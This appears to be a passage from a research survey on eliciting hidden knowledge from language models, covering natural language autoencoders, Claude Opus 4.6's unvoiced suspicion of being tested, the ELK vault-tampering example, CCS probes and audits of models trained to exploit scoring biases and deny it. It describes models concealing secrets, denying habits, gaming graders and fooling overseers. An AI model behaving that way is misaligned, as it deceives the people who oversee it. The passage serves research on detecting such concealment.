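The verbalizer's reward for a description is $-\|h - R(z)\|^2$. A true description and a false one receive the same reward if the reconstructor produces the same output from both. The formula does not compare the description with what the hidden state does in the model.

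Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with a description that makes two claims: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state. If the verbalizer replaced the second claim with one that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

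Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require true descriptions, but they looked for signs that it favours them. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false claim close to the text's subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which would be expected if the reconstructor responds to the subject rather than to truth. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's thinking. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

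*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested descriptions from a released verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B by replacing individual claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction when replaced. The true share is probably higher because the test has low sensitivity, but the score still seems to depend mainly on the general subject. Probes suggest that the hidden state often lacks the details, in which case the verbalizer is filling them in.

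Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial models whose hidden states had known contents. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote false claims that the reconstructor relied on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims continued to affect it.

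Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the variance they explained. This rules out codes that depend on exact phrasing, but paraphrasing preserves false claims, so a code like Dingeto's could survive.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Given these weaknesses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and then checking those themes another way. In their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model used it. In one, they mentioned Russian before the user's only obvious clue, the word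 "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. This confirms that the descriptions pointed to a real problem, but not that the model *believed* the user was Russian, since a state that only prepared a Russian reply could have produced similar descriptions.

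The audit also looked for suspicions that the model did not voice. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model expressed no such suspicion in its reply. To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply and had another model grade the description at each one. They counted the conversation as suspicious if any description indicated awareness of a test.

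Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the main results. According to the translations of its internal states, the model suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in 16 per cent of conversations that gave it a chance to do damage while coding. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations with users.

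Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they added a vector computed from a prompt saying that the model was being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. Making the prompts of eleven tests look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

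Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to these changes in the same way. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, but weaker against the added vector, which came from a direct statement about testing. Even so, a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one.

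The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If suspicious tokens were spread evenly, about one in 290 would be enough to flag 16 per cent of conversations. A low percentage can also understate how often the model is suspicious. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

### An audit with a known answer

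For a benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in the automated scoring of AI models. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Another model, acting as auditor, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour.

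According to Anthropic, auditors with the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, while auditors without them succeeded less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for looking inside the model. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. They helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, but not find significantly more of the habits.

This result does not show that the target's hidden states represented the Oxford study when it added the chocolate. The verbalizer began as a copy of the secretive model, so it had also been trained on documents about the study. It might have supplied the details of the study from its own training, even if the hidden state represented only chocolate in a recipe. An auditor may not care which copy supplied the information, since both learned it from the same documents. Repeating the test with a verbalizer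 made from an ordinary Haiku would help settle the question.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design. The researchers used verbalizers trained on ordinary models to describe how fine-tuning had changed the hidden states. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models trained to conceal one. The verbalizers had never been trained on differences, so the researchers first tested them on word arithmetic, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted word.

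### Descriptions compared with the model's own words

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best answer so far to the complaint that verbalizers only repeat the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the request. The model saw either the text itself or only descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states from that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

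The information was available in the text, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at inferring it. Qwen3-8B apparently encodes more about the writer than it can report when asked. This meets part of the standard for implicit knowledge, because the model fails to report the information under many plain wordings of the question. But nobody altered the information to test whether the model uses it, and the extra training might have made the verbalizer better at guessing about writers.

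More training does not reliably help. As Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalizer for longer, its descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for suggesting how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

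They also asked whether a description could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. A hidden state may contain little about what the model would have answered without the hint.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals more than descriptions of its hidden states. In July 2026, two researchers tested this on *monitors*, models that read a record of another model's work and judge whether it cheated. They trained a simple classifier to detect cheating from descriptions of the monitor's hidden state as it gave its verdict. The classifier beat the monitor's own verdict on all but one set of records. But a similar classifier trained on the monitor's written reasoning caught more of the cheating the verdict had missed, and a probe did best overall. The classifier that used descriptions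 still caught some cases that the one using written reasoning missed. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of their advantage over the verdict.

### When a translation counts as the model's knowledge

A fluent description could come from the hidden state, but it could also come from the text, the verbalizer's own knowledge or a private code. Each control below removes one of these alternatives or tests what the hidden state does.

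1. **Beat the text.** Give a comparable model the same text without the hidden states, and put the question in several ways. The descriptions should support more accurate answers, as Bazzani and Mossing's did.

2. **Change the state but not the text.** Find or create cases in which identical words accompany different internal states. The description should change with the state, which it almost never did in the test with missing facts.

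3. **Use a verbalizer that does not know the answer.** Teach a fact to the target model only, and make the verbalizer from an earlier copy. The secret-word tests do this.

4. **Check individual claims with an independent reader.** Change one claim at a time and see whether a separately trained reconstructor responds. A good score for the whole description says little about any sentence in it.

5. **Intervene on the state.** Edit the claim, use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the hidden state, and see whether the target model behaves as the new description predicts.

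Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried such interventions on Opus 4.6. When the model was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they rewrote the description of its hidden state to be about a mouse and added the resulting change to that state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, perhaps only because the edit promoted those words.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A prompt told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model normally gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its internal state made it give odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not ask for them. This is good evidence that the state influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it is still unclear whether the state is a belief about the reward or just a record of the instruction.

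A description that passed all five controls would show that a hidden state encodes something and that the model uses it, but it would still cover only one hidden state at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal the algorithms a model implements, and Haiku got its algorithm wrong when it explained its addition. A verbalizer might output "a number near 92" and "a sum ending in 5", but a researcher would have to work out how the model combined them.

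## Why a reporter trained on human judgments may not tell the truth

Most of the training methods described so far need somebody who knows the right answer to write the training examples or check the results. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do when a model knows something that nobody can check. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded.

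### The vault and the camera

Their main example is a vault that an AI system runs to protect a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for them to follow. The system includes a *predictor*, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

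One way to get a video that shows the diamond in place is to steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might fool them all, and the owners would be in an arms race with it. The predictor, however, has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that the camera will still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

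The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that its answers stay truthful in harder cases. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them.

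Suppose people label 100 training cases, none of which fools them.

| Case | Training cases | Diamond in the room? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | 20 | No | No | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering | 10 | No | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | 0 | No | (Yes) | No | Yes |

If each reporter gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.99 every time, they have the same training loss:

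$$L = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\ln p(\text{label}_i) = -\ln 0.99 \approx 0.010$$

Training on these labels does not favour either reporter. If people mislabel just one convincing fake as a real diamond, training favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. The direct translator assigns that label a probability of 0.01, which raises its loss to 0.056, while the human simulator's loss stays at 0.010.

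Searching for good plans makes the problem worse. Suppose the system considers 1,000 plans, of which 20 protect the diamond, 5 lose it but make it look safe on camera, and the rest fail visibly. A human simulator is wrong about only those 5 plans, or 0.5 per cent of the total, but they make up a fifth of the 25 plans it approves.

### A fluent answer to a different question

A model that fails to retrieve a fact often gives a wrong answer, but anyone who knows the fact can spot the mistake and try a hint, a different wording or worked examples. The small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem needed only a different cut-off between YES and NO, which researchers could set because they knew which conclusions were valid.

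A human simulator can easily find and phrase its answer, but it reports what a person would believe instead of what is true. More training on human labels would only make it better at this. People can't catch it by checking its answers, because it is right whenever they are able to check. It also need not be trying to deceive anyone, so removing a motive to lie would not help.

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a mild case of the same problem, since it is the explanation a person would have given. Researchers could check it by tracing the computation. Christiano and colleagues ask only about plain facts in the world, such as where the diamond is, and not about a model's own workings.

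### Proposals and counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ways of training the reporter through a two-player game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation in which that method would produce a human simulator. The situation must be possible but need not be likely. To keep the examples precise, the paper usually assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities.

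To create harder training cases, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true labels. If the operator exploits one of a hundred known software flaws, an observer may not think of that flaw, so a reporter that imitates the observer will make mistakes, while a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws will not. But the second reporter still reasons entirely with human concepts, and would miss an attack based on a physical effect in transistors that no human understands.

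AI assistants could teach people about such effects, which would allow even harder training cases. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but object that training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. The predictor could then continue to use knowledge that assistants with a similar amount of computation can't explain.

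**Penalties on complexity.** The human simulator and the honest translator fit the labels equally well, so training could add a penalty that is larger for the simulator. One might penalise complexity, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose a simulator takes a million units to describe, and the dictionary takes ten thousand for a small predictor and ten million for a huge one. The penalty then favours the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the huge one.

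**Penalizing computation time** is more promising, because a translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to do its own reasoning. This advantage disappears if the training cases require only reasoning that is easy for the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training cases would be hard enough to make honest translation faster.

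A related penalty applies to reporters that depend on the finished video, since the predictor should represent the theft before it computes what the camera will show. This penalty can fail if a robber disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe.

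Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across related situations, such as two that are almost identical except that tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that admits only the obvious tampering looks suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues think such a strategy probably always exists, though it might take more computation than answering honestly. They describe their argument for this as far from watertight.

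The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. Some proposals assumed that a human simulator would also be useful for other tasks that involve predicting people. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a simulator whose workings are too scrambled to help with those tasks.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

A translator can work only if the predictor represents something that can be put into human terms. In an easy case, the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator can search the points until it finds the diamond.

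A predictor might instead reason about atoms, or about large-scale patterns that don't involve individual objects. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mixture that a person would not recognise as concepts. They call matching such a model to human concepts *ontology identification*. The mismatch also defeats a more ambitious plan, in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best and use it to label the training cases. If that model has no variable for "diamond", they can predict the video perfectly and still not know how to label it.

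The problem may be milder in practice. People who had such a model could study how it produces its predictions, and the right match between its concepts and theirs might be obvious once they found it. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

### Why demand a solution for the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting a method because of one imaginary predictor. First, a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems surpass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. Second, researchers can test dozens of ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and today's models may be too weak to show the failures that matter. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case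 at perhaps 50 per cent.

Those who accept less also have a reasonable case. Ordinary training on easy questions may produce honest answers to hard ones, even though it is easy to imagine a network in which it does not. Or people may need only moderately capable systems, whose work they can still check in pieces, to help solve the rest of the problem. The disagreement is mostly about how much warning a failing method would give. A method that usually works is enough if its mistakes show up before they do much harm, but the human simulator is worrying because its mistakes do not show up.

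### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid the problems with human labels is to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use the logical structure of truth to find it in a model's hidden states. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", one of which must be true and the other false.

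They record the hidden state for each statement, then subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the last word. The probe gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true. For $n$ questions, with $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ as the two versions of question $i$, training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

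The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, and the models' own answers were right 62.8 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues raised the second figure to 67.2 per cent, closing about half the gap with CCS, by moving the cut-off so that each answer came up equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

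"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from the hidden states, went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent on the same model. This suggests that the misleading examples changed the model's answers more than its hidden states.

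CCS sorts statements into two groups but does not determine which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues scored it by treating as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to identify the true group without labels in principle.

### Other things that look like truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. Then

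$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

so a probe that reports the number of letters gets a perfect score. So does one that reports what a human judge would believe, which means that CCS cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator by its loss alone.

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, after the proposed answer. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, and many of the probes had instead learned to tell perfectly which word had been added.

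Real prompts are unlikely to end in "Banana", but they often contain opinions. When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a further experiment, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies, while doing well on other topics. Word matching cannot explain this, because the prompt did not include her answer for the text in question. Two simpler methods, which ignore the logic of truth and only look for the main pattern in the hidden states, mostly gave the correct topic.

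These simpler methods usually agreed with CCS, which suggests that CCS works largely because truth is prominent in tidy sets of questions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, and tries to remove distractions by grouping similar hidden states and normalising each group separately. This could remove the "Banana" distraction, but Alice's beliefs are a different kind of distraction because they have the same logical structure as the model's.

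Burns suggested that a model would hold only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe. Probes trained with labels avoid picking up irrelevant features such as the word "Banana", but the labels come from people, so a probe may learn to predict human judgments instead of what the model believes.

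### Describing a better judge

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers who had used AI agents to reduce several kinds of misbehaviour still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise. The agents had benchmarks for measuring their progress on misbehaviour such as deception.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, proposes training on flawed feedback and telling the model how it is flawed. Each training prompt includes a label that describes whoever will judge the reply. After training, the label describes a better judge than any used in training. For the vault, it might describe a judge whom no camera trick can fool.

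In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while endorsing one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the judge's "suggestibility", which was given in a label. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with the label set to zero, lower than any value in training. It wrongly agreed 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without labels. The result was unstable, as three of the nine training runs did not reduce the model's tendency to agree.

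However, for half of the training labels, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than endorsing it, so the model had plenty of practice at answering honestly when the label called for it. In the vault, by contrast, people cannot reward an honest report of undetectable tampering under any label.

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on politically slanted replies, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8 per cent of the pairs of replies even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent when the model was trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0 per cent, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

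Harris and colleagues raise the most relevant objection themselves. A model may learn to treat each label as a name for the real judges behind it and ignore a description of a judge who does not exist. It would then still simulate people, though more careful ones.

### What ARC is working on now

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center had a different approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason the predicted video shows a diamond, then testing whether the same reason applies in each new case. If the diamond appears for a different reason, something is wrong. In principle, this could work without translating the predictor's concepts into ours.

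The difficulty is defining a "reason". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a group that runs experiments without waiting for a definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not found one. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, said that nobody had turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner".

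ARC now mainly studies how to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, rather than by running it on many inputs. If a model tampers with the camera on one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. A calculation might reveal the risk without an example of the tampering, and developers could then train the model to reduce it. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some such calculation always does at least as well as random testing.

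The work is still far from dealing with models that have learned anything. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better calculations on networks with random weights, initially with eight hidden layers of 256 units. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported that a stronger conjecture, under which calculation would always beat random testing, is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The weaker matching sampling principle has not been disproved.

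Even a perfect calculation would need a precise definition of the behaviour to avoid. "The camera stops showing a diamond" is easy to define but is the wrong target, while defining "the diamond is gone" requires a way to identify the diamond within the model's own representation of the world. The June account describes the choice of target as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. It also raises the difficulty of distinguishing a system that makes the world good from one that makes its user think so, which is similar to the difficulty in the vault example.

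## Tests on models trained to misstate or withhold what they know

Researchers can score a method for eliciting hidden knowledge only if they know what the model knows. They can rarely be sure of this with an ordinary model, even when a probe finds the right answer in its hidden states. They therefore train models to know a particular thing and misstate or withhold it. Because they chose that thing, they can count how often a method finds it.

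### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built roughly a small-scale version of the vault problem. They fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, but followed a plausible but wrong rule if the name was Bob. For example, Bob's answer to whether a city is in the northern hemisphere is "yes" if the city lies east of Greenwich.

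Some of the prompts ask outright what Bob thinks, so a factually wrong answer can be the correct response. The models are therefore poor examples of concealment, but they are a reasonably good imitation of the human simulator, which also outputs what a fallible person would believe.

People can label only the cases they understand, so Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the share of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's knowledge that a probe recovered:

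$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Alice}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}$ measures how well a probe that has learned Bob's answers ranks true cases above false ones, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Alice}}$ measures the same for a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, these were 0.53 and 0.87. The best probe, which compared the hidden states for the two possible answers, scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the difference between those two values. It recovered 89 per cent when the test did not require generalizing from easy questions to hard ones.

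The model can apply some of Bob's rules only by working out the true answer. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model has to compute the real sum. But the best probe did even better on the hemisphere questions, where Bob's rule requires only the longitude. It recovered 92 per cent of the gap there, so the models seem to encode the true answer even when the rule doesn't require it.

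The results depended heavily on the layer probed. Early layers gave little signal. Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. Even in the last layer, a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts could still find the truth (AUC 0.862, against 0.867 for Alice). But in Alice's prompts the truth and the model's next word always agree, so a late-layer probe trained on them can learn either. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe's margin above chance on Alice's questions is at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin, which requires no labels for Bob.

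Contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth without labels, recovered 54 per cent of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when it used all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is a serious disappointment, because the point of doing without labels is to train on questions nobody can answer.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged cases where the outputs looked different. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The detectors did worst on question sets where the model had barely learned Bob's rule, which suggests they were responding to the wrong answers and not just to the name.

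### Models that use a secret and deny it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models that do conceal something. There were three kinds:

- A model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word itself never appears in the training data, only hints and refusals.
- A model whose advice fits a user of one sex, for instance on how much iron to eat, but which denies knowing the user's sex.
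- A model that follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but never reveals what the instruction was.

All three used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that had been told them openly.

The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and given one prompt, one reply, and the output of one elicitation method. It then made one guess if the secret was a word or the user's sex, and up to five if it was an instruction. Internal methods list words or features that the audited model's hidden states seem to represent. Output-based methods change the audited model's input or how it generates text, and the most successful ones had it continue a text instead of answering a question.

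| What the auditor had | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, reply only | 42% | 24% | 52% |
| Ordinary request, best internal method | 85% | 49% | 85% |
| Direct demand for the secret, reply only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Direct demand, best internal method | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Direct demand, best output-based method | 7% | 97% | 98% |

(The figures for the instruction are similarity scores for the best guess, and guessing the user's sex at random gives 50 per cent.)

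Output-based methods did best whenever someone demanded the secret. Internal methods can find a secret only if the hidden states represent it at that moment, and a model can refuse a demand without representing the secret. This was clearest with the secret word, where internal methods doubled the auditor's success while the model was making up hints, which required the word, but found almost nothing when it merely refused. No single internal method was best for all three secrets, and an auditor in a real case would not know which to trust.

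After a direct demand, activation oracles named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, more often than any method in the table. They did far worse than the best output-based method on the encoded instruction. Small choices in setup had large effects. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle with narrower training named the word 4.4 per cent of the time when it received the hidden states for the whole prompt, and 21.6 per cent when it received only the hidden state where the reply begins.

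### A second personality that reviews the first

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The adapter stays off while the model replies to a user, so it cannot affect the reply. The researchers then switch it on and add a short text calling for an honest review. The model writes an assessment of what it has just done and ends with PASS or FAIL.

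Training required reviews containing information that a reader could not infer from the reply alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore wrote two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour, such as telling the model to avoid upsetting the author of an essay. It then reviewed each reply knowing which instructions the model had been given.

The main test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases described in the fictitious Oxford study and to deny doing so. Half of the replies exploited a bias.

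| Reviewer | Biased replies caught | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The same model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The same model, adapter active only after the reply | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The adapter's training examples contained none of these biases, yet the reviews often described the right one and sometimes named the Oxford study. That information can only have come from the model's earlier training. A version of the adapter trained without anything related to exploiting a scoring system also averaged 96.0 per cent.

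The comparison with ordinary Llama is not entirely fair, because that model was not trained to write reviews. Giving it the same adapter training would show how much of the 24-point lead comes from knowledge of the biases. In the best version, the adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation, so the review draws on new hidden states rather than those that produced the reply. When Dietz and colleagues had the adapter use the original hidden states, the average fell to 84.8 per cent. The experiment is strong evidence that an adapter can bring out what a model has learned about itself, but weaker evidence that the review describes what happened in the model while it wrote the reply.

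Dietz and colleagues tried to measure this second part in Gemma 3 12B. They paired replies with the wrong instructions, which should mislead a reviewer that relies on those instructions. Accuracy dropped by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained and tested on Gemma's replies, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's. They attributed the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of replies could differ in other ways, but it suggests that the reviewer relies on visible clues about as much as on any private knowledge.

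### How the test model's training affects the score

A secret that researchers add through brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models on web text unrelated to their training, and subtracted the original models' hidden states from those of the fine-tuned models. The average difference over the first five tokens revealed what the models had been trained on. In a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the hidden states made the model write about cake. An AI investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

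Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned what it was being trained on less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an early draft, where they had not mixed in ordinary conversations and internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They trained the final models on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

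Other details of the training also affect the results. With the quirky models, updating all the weights instead of a small added set lowered the best probe's share of the gap from 76 to 69 per cent. When the questions for one model came in many wordings, contrast-consistent search fell from 67 per cent to about zero, while most of the probes trained with labels declined little.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests. Some versions learned the habit from documents that described it and others from conversations that displayed it. The researchers then trained each version to deny the habit, using one of two methods. An AI investigator had ten guesses to identify each version's habit. Averaged over all its tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent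 of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training in denial.

The ranking of the tools did not carry over. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the investigator's success rate compared with plain chatting, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. Pushing the hidden states towards honesty cut the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A method tested on only one kind of model can therefore look much better than it is.

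### Concealment that the experimenters did not install

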